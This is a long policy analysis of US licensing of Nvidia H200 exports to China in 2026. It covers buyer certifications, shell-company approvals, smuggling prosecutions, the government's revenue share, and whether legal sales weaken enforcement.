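Washington's concern about a licensed chip depends partly on who uses it. The January 2026 rule makes exporters document the chip, the buyer and the buyer's own customers in advance. Few H200s had shipped by July, as Quaggin reported, so most of the evidence on how well this requirement works dates from the autumn.

### What an exporter has to show

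The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers case-by-case review only for chips that fall below its two performance ceilings and were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't get this review for a new chip designed, like the H20, to fit just under export limits. The exporter must also make a series of certifications, or BIS applies the presumption of denial. Even with the certifications, BIS and the other reviewing agencies can refuse the application.

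| Condition | What the exporter supplies | Who can check it before export | Once the chip is in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible chip | Processing power, memory size and bandwidth, interconnect speed, peak power use | An independent US laboratory | Nothing more to check |
| Sales to China at most half of US sales of the same chip | Shipment figures since the chip's launch | BIS, from company records | Nothing more to check |
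| No loss to US customers | Data on supply, orders and factory capacity | BIS, largely from the exporter's own data | Nothing more to check |
| No military or Entity List users | A confirmation | BIS and other agencies, from ownership records and intelligence | The buyer can resell the chip or share it |
| Screening of cloud customers | The buyer's screening procedures and a list of intended remote users | BIS can look up the names | The buyer decides who logs in |
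| Physical security | A description of the buyer's arrangements | BIS, on paper | Only a site visit would show whether the description is true |

The laboratory test is the strongest of these conditions. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It chooses a sample from each batch, and BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time. The test would make it hard for an exporter to slip Blackwells into a shipment of H200s, but it does not affect who will use the chips.

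The condition on American supply is harder to check because it concerns what would have happened without the sale. The exporter certifies that the sale won't delay any US order for its advanced chips beyond normal lead times, and that it won't divert factory capacity from American customers. The condition doesn't mention memory chips, although the H200 and B200 compete for them. A memory shortage would matter only if it delayed an American order beyond the normal lead time, and lead times get longer in a shortage.

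Most of the remaining conditions are promises about the buyer's behaviour. A cloud company must prevent military users and organisations on the Entity List from using the chips. It must also promise not to share the weights (learned parameters) of models trained on them with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop it from publishing those of a model trained on licensed H200s, but BIS would have trouble finding out which chips Alibaba had used.

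BIS commits to routinely confirming "relevant elements" of the certifications, by whatever methods it chooses, but the rule doesn't provide for inspections after delivery. American officials can visit a data centre in China only if Beijing agrees. A buyer who wants to resell a chip inside China needs a US licence and should expect a refusal, but no Chinese authority will enforce that requirement. Chips that report their own location could help, but the rule doesn't require them.

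CNAS judged most of the safeguards nearly unenforceable. That seems right for the promises about users but too harsh for the laboratory test and the volume cap, which BIS can check against evidence in the United States. The enforceable conditions limit which chips China gets and how many, but they do little to control who uses them.

### What a licence makes visible

A licensed sale still gives the US government information that a smuggled one doesn't. BIS knows the seller, the product, the approved quantity and the declared buyer before the chip leaves the country. With smuggling, investigators have to reconstruct all of this afterwards, and Epoch AI assumes that only a quarter of diverted compute has been discovered.

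Both sides of a licensed sale also have something to lose. Exporters who lie to BIS commit an offence, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff warned them of "certification risk" in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Tencent's approvals cover 150,000 chips, which would be worth about $4 billion at $27,000 each. Tencent would be reckless to endanger those approvals by passing a few servers to a weapons laboratory, whereas a Shenzhen dealer has no licence to lose.

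Outsiders can use the licence records too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give licence information to the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee on request. Congressman Gregory Meeks's office announced that he and Senator Elizabeth Warren had made such a request about the planned chip sales to China. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips.

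Approved sales can be listed by buyer and quantity, but nobody could produce such a list for smuggled chips. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

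BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested. The number approved is very close to 890,000, CNAS's estimate of the full quota, so the low approval rate may reflect the cap rather than strict screening.

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the four named companies are also on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Commerce Department has therefore licensed sales to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, though some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The list is separate from the Entity List and doesn't itself block exports.

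Records help only if officials have time to examine them and are free to act on what they find. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

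### Approved buyers with empty offices

In November 2026 the New York Times published an investigation into some of the approved companies. Its Turkish version, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), describes the registered address of one of them, New Matrix, as an empty shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The company was 17 months old, and BIS had cleared it to build H200s into servers.

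The building's directory didn't list New Matrix, and the park's managers had no record of it. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), an English summary of the investigation, reports that two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

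The reporters had found a similar case in September. Maginfra, another approved company, had an apparently unused office, and analysts linked the company to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. Two more approved companies, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to suppliers of the Chinese military. In all, BIS had cleared about two dozen firms to buy or handle H200s.

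BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Those figures cover enforcement in general and don't show how New Matrix passed the review. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo replied that the Chinese military would be foolish to rely on American chips, and pointed to Beijing's tight limits on H200 imports. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure buyers followed the licence terms.

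None of this proves that a licensed chip reached a forbidden user. The reporters did not trace any chips, and a real company can have a registered address it doesn't use. But New Matrix's identity is especially important because it is a server assembler, which passes its products on to other companies. BIS can learn little about the final user from New Matrix's name unless it also knows who the customers are. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that Lenovo and Foxconn have approval as distributors. New Matrix, a 17-month-old company with an empty office, has much less to lose than these large companies, which have reputations and American business to protect.

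The Wire China used procurement records to chart contracts that Nvidia's established partners in China had won from organisations on the Entity List, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors and buyers whose names are hidden in the records. The contracts may not have involved restricted chips, but they show that a trusted supplier can also do business with forbidden buyers.

The investigation provides evidence both for and against licensing. BIS approved companies that would have looked doubtful to anyone who visited their registered addresses. But the reporters had those addresses only because someone had applied for a licence. In smuggling cases, front companies usually become known only after the chips are gone.

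### The H200s at a military-linked university

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s on 21 October 2026. Baptista (2026) found the purchase in procurement records and reported it for Reuters in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The university paid a local supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (lasereye, 2026), a forum post that reproduces a summary of the Reuters report.

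The records don't show how the two chips entered China. A licence for the university itself is very unlikely, since exporters must certify that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. That leaves smuggling or diversion from a licensed buyer. Both routes were open by October, because Nvidia had begun delivering licensed H200s over the summer.

We can't tell from the price whether the chips were licensed or smuggled, because either kind could have sold for about $61,500 each in the autumn's shortage. That is roughly 80 percent more than a licensed H200 would cost at $27,000 plus the 25 percent payment to the US government, and about 50 percent more than a smuggled one cost in January. If other licensed buyers could sell at the same price, they would have a real incentive to divert chips, because they would make nearly $28,000 on each one.

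Smuggling is the more likely explanation. Licensed chips have gone mainly to large technology companies that are short of compute and have little reason to sell two of them through a small firm in Xi'an. Chinese universities were also buying restricted chips before any licensed H200s arrived. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counts at least 56 such chips in procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, worth $1.7 million in total. C4ADS also found that the contracts went through companies without the proper credentials and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

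The university could also use the chips remotely. In 2026 it signed five contracts with Chinese companies to rent computing power that included H200s and other advanced Nvidia processors. If any of those companies had a licence, the rental would have broken its conditions on remote users, but an inspector who visited the company's data centre would still have found every H200 in place. To catch the breach, BIS would need to see the company's customer records or, as Reuters did, happen upon a public procurement notice.

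### How legal chips can hide illegal ones

The US had controlled exports of the H200 since the chip came on the market, so until licensed deliveries began in 2026, an investigator who found one in China could be almost certain that someone had broken US law. By October, finding one was much weaker evidence of a violation, because the investigator first had to find out whether BIS had licensed that particular chip, and to whom. Economists who study illegal trade worry that legal sales can hide illegal ones in this way.

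Licensed sales add another way to conceal smuggled chips. C4ADS found that Chinese buyers often hide restricted processors in large orders covering many products and suppliers. If an H200 turns up in such an order, the seller can now claim that it came from a licensed shipment. A customer can make the same claim when asking Nvidia or a server maker for repairs.

However, the relaxed policy covers only direct exports from the United States, so an H200 on its way from Malaysia to China remains suspect. Masking is therefore weak along the transit routes where many seizures happen and much stronger in Hong Kong and mainland China. It also doesn't hide smuggled B300s, because BIS has licensed none for China. Blackwell chips, which include the B300, made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

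Buyers in China rarely need to deceive the police, since buying a smuggled chip is generally legal there. A seller might instead want to mislead American investigators, Nvidia and foreign business partners. Licensed chips are most useful as cover to a company that has a licence or other American business to protect, because it could mix smuggled H200s with licensed ones and claim that all of them were legal.

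### The ivory sale of 2008

The best-known test of whether legal sales shrink a black market comes from the ivory trade. Governments banned international trade in ivory in 1989, but in 2008 they allowed four southern African countries to make a one-time sale of about 100 tonnes of stockpiled ivory to China and Japan. Supporters hoped the legal ivory would undercut poachers, much as licensed chips are supposed to undercut smugglers.

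Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar tested this in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (2016). They used records that field staff at sites across Africa and Asia had kept since the early 2000s, noting whether poachers had killed each elephant they found dead. Hsiang and Sekar compared the share of illegal killings before and after governments announced the sale. They estimated that illegal ivory production jumped by about 66 percent, with no similar change in natural deaths, and that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 percent.

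They suggested that the sale could have increased demand by making ivory more acceptable, or reduced smugglers' costs by making poached ivory easier to pass off as legal. Their data can't separate the two effects, so the study is evidence that a legal sale can backfire, but it doesn't measure masking.

Critics questioned even that, because the sale affected every site at once and left no unaffected elephants for comparison. Rising Chinese incomes or the financial crisis that year might also have explained the jump. Hsiang and Sekar looked for sudden changes in other variables that might explain it and found none, but they couldn't rule out every cause. The statisticians Fiona Underwood and Robert Burn also objected to how the study handled the carcass data. Data from sites with few carcasses can vary widely from year to year, so the result may depend on how much weight those sites receive.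 Hsiang and Sekar defended their finding, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Masking should be harder with chips than with ivory. A carver can cut a tusk into dozens of trinkets that nobody can easily trace to a particular elephant, whereas an H200 has a serial number that software can read while the chip is running. If exporters gave BIS the serial numbers of licensed chips, an investigator could check a suspicious one in minutes. But the January rule doesn't require them to, and the investigator would still need access to the machine or a reliable copy of the chip's serial number.

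Licensed sales can increase demand for smuggled chips. Licensed H200s keep Chinese developers working with Nvidia's software, which makes a smuggled B300 more useful to a company that can't get enough licensed chips. Legal sales don't raise demand by removing a stigma, because Nvidia chips carry none.

Masking also complicates the test based on prices and quantities. The black-market price falls both when buyers switch to legal chips and when legal sales make smuggling cheaper and safer, but in the second case the quantity smuggled rises. Prices rose during 2026, so neither effect was strong enough to outweigh the shortage. If Beijing released the H200s stored in Hong Kong, a drop in the price of smuggled ones wouldn't by itself show which effect had caused it. Comparing the serial numbers of H200s on sale in Shenzhen with exporters' shipping records would show how many were smuggled and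 how many had leaked from licensed buyers.

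## Do legal sales weaken the credibility of enforcement?

Legal sales could also weaken the ban by changing expectations and incentives. Smugglers may come to think that Washington will soon lift it, and judges and juries may doubt that a chip is dangerous if the government licenses it. Other countries may resent having to police a trade that the United States itself permits. A government that earns money on each chip also has a reason to approve more sales. These concerns are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. American prosecutors brought their largest known chip-smuggling case after the president had approved H200 sales to China.

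### A ban that may not last

Even before the reversals of July and December, the Trump administration wavered over banning the H20. In early April 2025, Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. Michigan Public (2025) reported on 9 April that the White House had then put new H20 restrictions on hold, although officials had worked on them for months and could have issued them that week. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026).

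These reversals could encourage smuggling because prosecutions are slow. Wally Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder, is due in court in May 2027 in a case that includes shipments from spring 2025. Someone who smuggles a chip today may hope for leniency if the chip is legal to sell to China by the time the case reaches trial. Compliance staff at server makers may also check customers less carefully if they expect the rule to disappear.

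But expecting legalisation can also discourage smuggling. A dealer who has paid for a stock of banned chips loses money if Washington legalises them, and customers may put off buying, as some apparently did in July 2025. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Some alleged smugglers apparently still took enforcement seriously after President Trump announced the H200 sales. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors in the Supermicro case say a recording from 18 December 2025, ten days after the announcement, captured the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. A Commerce Department inspection was due the next day. But the servers in that case held Blackwell chips, which the government had not legalised, so the episode is weak evidence of how H200 smugglers viewed enforcement.

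A Houston smuggling ring that dealt in H100s and H200s seems to have worried less. In February 2025, BIS agents stopped one of its shipments in Atlanta. The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who had bought the chips, responded by switching to a network of warehouses around New York. Workers there covered Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, SANDKYAN. When agents quietly removed the chips from a New Jersey warehouse in May, the ring apparently assumed thieves had taken them. Someone connected to the intended buyer offered an undercover agent $1 million for their return, and an associate wired the money to a government-controlled account.

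All this happened before Washington had licensed any H200s, so those licences can't explain the ring's lack of caution. A better explanation is that smugglers had rarely been caught before.

### Prosecuting people over a chip that is now legal

The Justice Department announced the Houston case, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. Hsu had pleaded guilty in October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty.

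US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said that the country that controls restricted AI chips will control AI. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, he compared the difference between those chips and the weaker ones approved for export to the difference between shooting a bullet and throwing one. Hours later, the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

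Lawyers for one of the two defendants used the contradiction to argue that records of Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic White House material about the relaxed policy, reasoning that the president and the Justice Department together make up the prosecuting branch of government. He had indicated he would dismiss the case if they did not comply, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The department replied that the communications were privileged.

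Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt dropped the demand on 15 June, the day the trial was due to begin, in an order that also delayed the trial. This is the clearest known case of the new policy complicating a prosecution. The episode put the prosecution at risk for a few weeks, but Hoyt did not accept that the policy made the defendants innocent.

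The charges are for exporting a controlled chip without the required licence, so they don't depend on whether the H200 is too dangerous to sell. A policy announced in December can't license a shipment that left in May. Governments also license arms exports while prosecuting arms smugglers. In CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, said prosecutors must still enforce the law as it stood at the time. She added that an unmonitored black market undermines any attempt to control where chips go, which is a problem even for people who favour some sales. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce licensing officer to explain that Trump's remarks had not changed the rules then in force.

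The contradiction between licensing chip sales and prosecuting smugglers matters more where people have discretion. Prosecutors choose which cases to pursue, jurors may sympathise with a defendant who sold a chip that Nvidia now sells to China under licence, and judges consider the seriousness of the crime at sentencing. Investigators in the Houston case described the H100 and H200 as some of the most sensitive technologies under US export law, but a defence lawyer can now answer that BIS has licensed H200 sales to Alibaba.

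Still, no known plea or sentence has depended on this argument. Hsu pleaded guilty two months before Trump's announcement, so his plea can't have been a response to it. The argument is also much weaker in Blackwell cases, including Supermicro's, because BIS hasn't licensed any of those chips for China. If Washington approved Blackwell sales before Liaw's trial, prosecutors would face the same problem as in Houston, but in a far larger case.

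The president's habit of commenting on cases can complicate a prosecution, and would still do so if all the licensed sales stopped. He has said that Jensen Huang, who faces no charges, was "completely exonerated". Wu (2026) points out in *Before We Close the NVIDIA Case, Did Anyone Open It?* that if the Justice Department ever did bring charges, defence lawyers would ask to see the findings behind that statement.

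### Asking other countries to help

Transit countries have an obvious complaint about the January 2026 rule. Nvidia can get a licence to ship an H200 from the United States to Alibaba, but a Malaysian company that wants to sell Alibaba the same chip would probably be refused one. The US government has a security reason for the distinction, since BIS can have chips tested and buyers vetted before a direct shipment leaves the country. The Malaysian government may see it more as protection for American sellers.

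The complaint is stronger when Washington asks allies to give up their own sales. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would require the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The Next Web reports that the bill would end the Dutch company ASML's remaining sales to China and stop it from servicing machines already there. The committee advanced the bill three months after the United States had allowed H200 sales to China and arranged to take a share of the proceeds.

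So far there is little sign that resentment has reduced cooperation against smuggling. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people who allegedly planned to divert B300 servers. According to EconoTimes, 74 of the 130 servers in the indictment allegedly reached China, which would supply the computing power of about 1,350 H100s. Chip traders also listed Malaysian investigations among the reasons that supplies dried up in 2026.

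The Taiwanese case concerned a chip that the United States still bans, so it doesn't show whether allies will police a trade that the United States permits. A transit country's treatment of smuggled H200s would show that, but no well-known case has arisen since licensing began. Taiwan also has its own reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, and Malaysia and Thailand don't share them to the same degree.

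Weak American rules explain more of the past smuggling than partner governments' reluctance to help. In a Los Angeles case, exporters labelled shipments as bound for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors said that neither destination required a licence at the time, so officials there had no American licence to check. BIS has since required licences for both countries, which moves the check to the American side and makes it less dependent on foreign cooperation.

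### The government's share of the sales

As a condition of the H20 licences of August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the Chinese sales. In CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, the trade expert William Reinsch calls the charge unprecedented and makes two legal objections to it. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports from the states, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, forbids charging a fee for an export licence.

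The government could have replied that many of the chips ship from Taiwan and so aren't exports from any American state. It could also have said that the payment was a share of revenue and not a tax on the goods, but Reinsch thought earlier cases made that argument unlikely to succeed. The more practical obstacle to a lawsuit was that, apart from the two companies, which had already agreed to pay, it was unclear who would have standing to sue.

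For the H200, the administration found a different way to collect payment. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, chips made in Taiwan first go to the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff, and then to China. The payment is formally an import tax, which the Constitution allows, rather than a licence fee. This route also brings the chips to the country where the independent laboratory must test them.

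Yet routing H200s through the United States weakens one of the government's possible defences, because the chips then leave from an American state and officials could no longer rely on their Taiwanese origin. A court that looked beyond the tariff's form might still call it an export tax, since the chips enter the country only to leave again. Nvidia would be the natural company to bring that challenge, but it has strong reasons not to antagonise the government that grants its licences.

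There appears to be no public total of what the two arrangements have raised, but the sales figures give a rough idea.

| Arrangement | Sales | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| H20, 15 percent, as Nvidia hoped | $15 billion a year | $2.3 billion a year |
| H20, 15 percent, in practice | Few chips sold | Little |
| H200, 25 percent, to 24 February 2026 | None | None |
| Licensed chips, 25 percent, August to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | About $600 million |
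| H200, 25 percent, if China bought the full quota | $24 billion | $6 billion |

The February entry comes from congressional testimony by David Peters of the Commerce Department, which Bloomberg reported. The $600 million figure is based on the assumption that customs officers valued the chips at their selling price. The last row uses CNAS's quota of 890,000 chips and a price of $27,000 each.

These sums are small for the American government. Even the $6 billion is about 0.1 percent of annual federal revenue, and tariff money goes to the Treasury, not to BIS. The 15 percent terms also emerged a month after the administration had promised to let H20 sales resume, which suggests that money was not the main motive. Officials had other reasons to approve sales, chiefly to hold back Huawei. Some critics suspected that the payments, or Trump's wish for a meeting with Xi Jinping, had softened the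 policy, but nobody has shown that BIS approved a particular licence for the money.

The payments give the government a reason to pursue some smugglers, because the Treasury loses $6,750 when a buyer chooses a smuggled H200 over a licensed one at $27,000. The payments are more likely to weaken enforcement after a sale, when officials have to decide whether to suspend a doubtful buyer whose orders bring in revenue.

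Reinsch was less concerned about revenue than about the message that national security is for sale. A company that believes this will put more effort into lobbying for exceptions and less into checking its customers. This seems the more serious danger, and it doesn't depend on how much money the government collects.

### Enforcement since the sales resumed

Judging by the cases that have become public, smuggling prosecutions have grown in number and size, which suggests that legal sales have not made American officials lose interest in smuggling.

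| Case | Charges made public | When the alleged smuggling took place | Alleged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese nationals, Los Angeles | August 2025 | October 2022 to July 2025 | Not given |
| Four defendants, Florida | November 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | Not given |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | December 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million |
| Supermicro employees and a contractor | March 2026 | Includes April and May 2025 | $2.5 billion |
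| Earthmade, California | October 2026 | 2023 to 2024 | Over $300 million |

In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors accuse Liaw, a Supermicro contractor named Sun, and the company's then general manager in Taiwan of diverting servers to Chinese buyers through a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the 2,107 servers Supermicro's compliance team counted in August 2025 were dummies that didn't work, and that the real ones had already gone to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and the former general manager remains at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

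Sun first denied the charges but later pleaded guilty. Holloway (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*, reported the admission in October. EconoTimes describes a plea agreement that covers four counts and requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. His cooperation makes the case against the others stronger than an indictment alone would.

The Earthmade case is at an earlier stage. Federal agents arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and sent servers through third countries. Officials again said the chips were vital to national security, this time with H200 licences already in force.

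These cases show that prosecutors kept working, but they are much weaker evidence about current smuggling. According to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026), Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, before Washington reversed its policy on either chip. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying where chips are, notes that investigators typically reconstruct diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. If officials lost interest in enforcement during 2026, new prosecutions might not fall until 2028.

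Commerce's own figures have a similar weakness. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that the government was stepping up its efforts against smuggling. In December the department said that its penalties for export violations of all kinds had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that authorities had charged more than 300 people and five corporations. The twentyfold rise in penalties is evidence against a general retreat from enforcement, but a few large settlements can dominate a single year, and the 2025 total predates BIS's H200 rule.

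The trend in staffing is unclear. BIS has hired new enforcement officers, but The Wire China describes a steady exodus of employees since the start of 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technology. The agency's enforcement resources were already limited. Caleb Withers of CNAS, quoted in CyberScoop, said that a single shipment of advanced chips can cost more than BIS's annual enforcement budget.

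The most serious evidence of weakened credibility is a set of allegations against the Commerce Department's leaders. International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026) reports that Congressman Brian Mast accused Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, of helping Nvidia get around the controls and failing to act on suspected smuggling. The department disputes this and cites the penalties and charges above. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports a broader allegation against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies. One source told CBS that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI.

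Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands of unaccounted-for chips. Investigators in the Megaspeed inquiry had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler after the company's lawyer called him, according to *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) from YAC News, a smaller outlet. Commerce has not said who gave that order.

These allegations are unproven, and even if they are true, officials may have been protecting Nvidia for reasons unrelated to the licences. But licensing does create a conflict of interest, because an official who wants the sales to succeed has a reason to dislike an investigation that embarrasses the seller. Kessler oversees both the staff who approve Nvidia's sales and the investigators who track where its chips go, and he had reportedly pressed for faster H200 approvals.

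Senior senators from both parties have pushed in the other direction. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that the door to China "must be slammed shut" if advanced chips were going through it. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said one of the main questions was why the government had let Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put profits ahead of national security. Both statements are in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

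Huang conceded at the hearing that smuggling was happening, and Warren pressed him on earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. He denied that these were lies, saying he had believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Mollman reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look inside some of the boxes.

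Huang's admission will make it harder for Nvidia and its partners to dismiss warning signs about a customer. He also pointed to Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia developed to help locate its chips. Rajaraman and colleagues describe Nvidia's fleet-management service as opt-in software that the operator installs and can remove, so it would do little against an operator who is smuggling the chips.

On the public record, enforcement grew stronger after legal sales resumed. Prosecutors brought bigger cases, BIS extended its licence requirements, and traders complained that their routes had closed. The allegations against Commerce officials mean enforcement might have grown stronger still, but they don't show that the sales themselves held it back.

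### Has anyone measured deterrence?

Nobody appears to have measured how much the threat of punishment deters chip smugglers, either before or after the licences. Penalties and arrests show what officials did, but not how many deals people decided against, because those deals leave no court records.

Black-market prices allow a rough check on how much risk dealers thought they were running. Suppose a dealer buys servers at the American price C, sells them in China at price P, and loses a fraction q of them to seizures. The dealer breaks even when

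(1 − q) × P = C, so q = 1 − C / P

Dealers would stop smuggling if they expected to lose a larger share than q. Transport, bribes and the risk of prison would make them stop at a smaller share, so q is an upper limit on the share they expected to lose, provided they paid about the American price.

| Date | Server | Black-market premium | Highest loss rate at which a dealer breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
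| July 2025 | B200 | 50% | 33% |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 13% | 12% |
| April 2026 | B300 | 82% | 45% |
| December 2026 (asking price) | B300 | 445% | 82% |

The 13 percent premium in late 2025 wouldn't have covered the loss of even one server in eight, so dealers must have thought seizures were rare. Enforcement therefore had little credibility even before BIS licensed any H200s, though it had already licensed H20s.

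The later figures don't establish that dealers came to expect heavy losses, because scarcity alone can raise the premium. A dealer who charges $3 million for a server may face no more risk than before. The Supermicro arrests probably frightened some intermediaries, since industry sources said the shortage began with that prosecution. This timing is the closest thing to evidence of deterrence, but arrests also remove smugglers and close routes directly, and prices would rise whether the remaining smugglers were frightened or had lost their suppliers.

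High prices also make the same punishment less of a deterrent. In late 2025, a smuggler could make about $65,000 before expenses by getting a B300 server into China. At December 2026's asking price, the smuggler would make about $2.45 million before expenses. The maximum prison terms in the Houston case, 10 years for smuggling and 20 for conspiring to break export law, would be the same for either amount. If enforcement makes chips scarce, it therefore has to keep raising the chance of getting caught, or the higher reward will attract new smugglers.

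Comparing H200 smuggling with B300 smuggling would better test whether licences themselves weaken deterrence. Since January 2026 the United States has licensed sales of the H200 to China but not the B300, while the same investigators and prosecutors have policed both. If licensing makes smugglers bolder, H200 smuggling should have fallen less or grown more than B300 smuggling, after allowing for differences in demand and for customers who moved to legal chips. This test would require separate counts of each chip smuggled into China, and existing estimates are too rough to provide them.

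## Can licensed sales and enforcement be combined?

The United States can license chip sales to China or ban them, and it can police smuggling strictly or lightly. The table compares the four resulting policies, with a rough figure for how much Nvidia compute each might let into China in a year. The figures are based on Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e during 2025, and on the assumptions that strict policing would halve that amount and that each H100e sold legally displaces 0.2 H100e of smuggling. Where two totals appear, the lower is for sales of 200,000 H200s, about the limit Beijing reportedly set in July 2026, and the higher is for sales of the full quota of 890,000.

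| Policy | Demand for smuggled chips | Nvidia compute reaching China (H100e) | Work left for enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell, police lightly | Weaker for H200s, strong for cheap Blackwells | 640,000 or 1,192,000 | Mostly reading licence applications |
| Sell, police strictly | Weakest | 400,000 or 952,000 | Checking licensed buyers as well as pursuing smugglers |
| Ban, police strictly | Strong, at high prices | 240,000 | Pursuing smugglers who earn more on each chip |
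| Ban, police lightly | Strong, and often satisfied | 480,000 | A few large cases |

A strict ban lets in the least compute. On these assumptions, strict policing with licensed sales of fewer than 300,000 H200s also lets in less than a poorly enforced ban, but a filled quota lets in about twice as much. Strict policing may lower the displacement rate, but even if the rate fell to zero, 200,000 licensed chips would bring the total only to 440,000. The weakest assumption is that strict policing halves smuggling, which nobody has shown.

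Few people openly argue for selling chips and policing lightly. David Sacks came closest in 2025. He defended sales and played down smuggling, but favoured physical audits of chips abroad, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note on the H20's return. The best argument for this policy is that BIS has a small budget and wouldn't need to investigate buyers who switch to licensed chips. But light policing could remove the buyers' reason to switch. A licensed H200 server at $275,000 is cheaper per H100e than a smuggled B300 server only if the black-market premium is above about 14 percent, and in late 2025 it was 13 percent.

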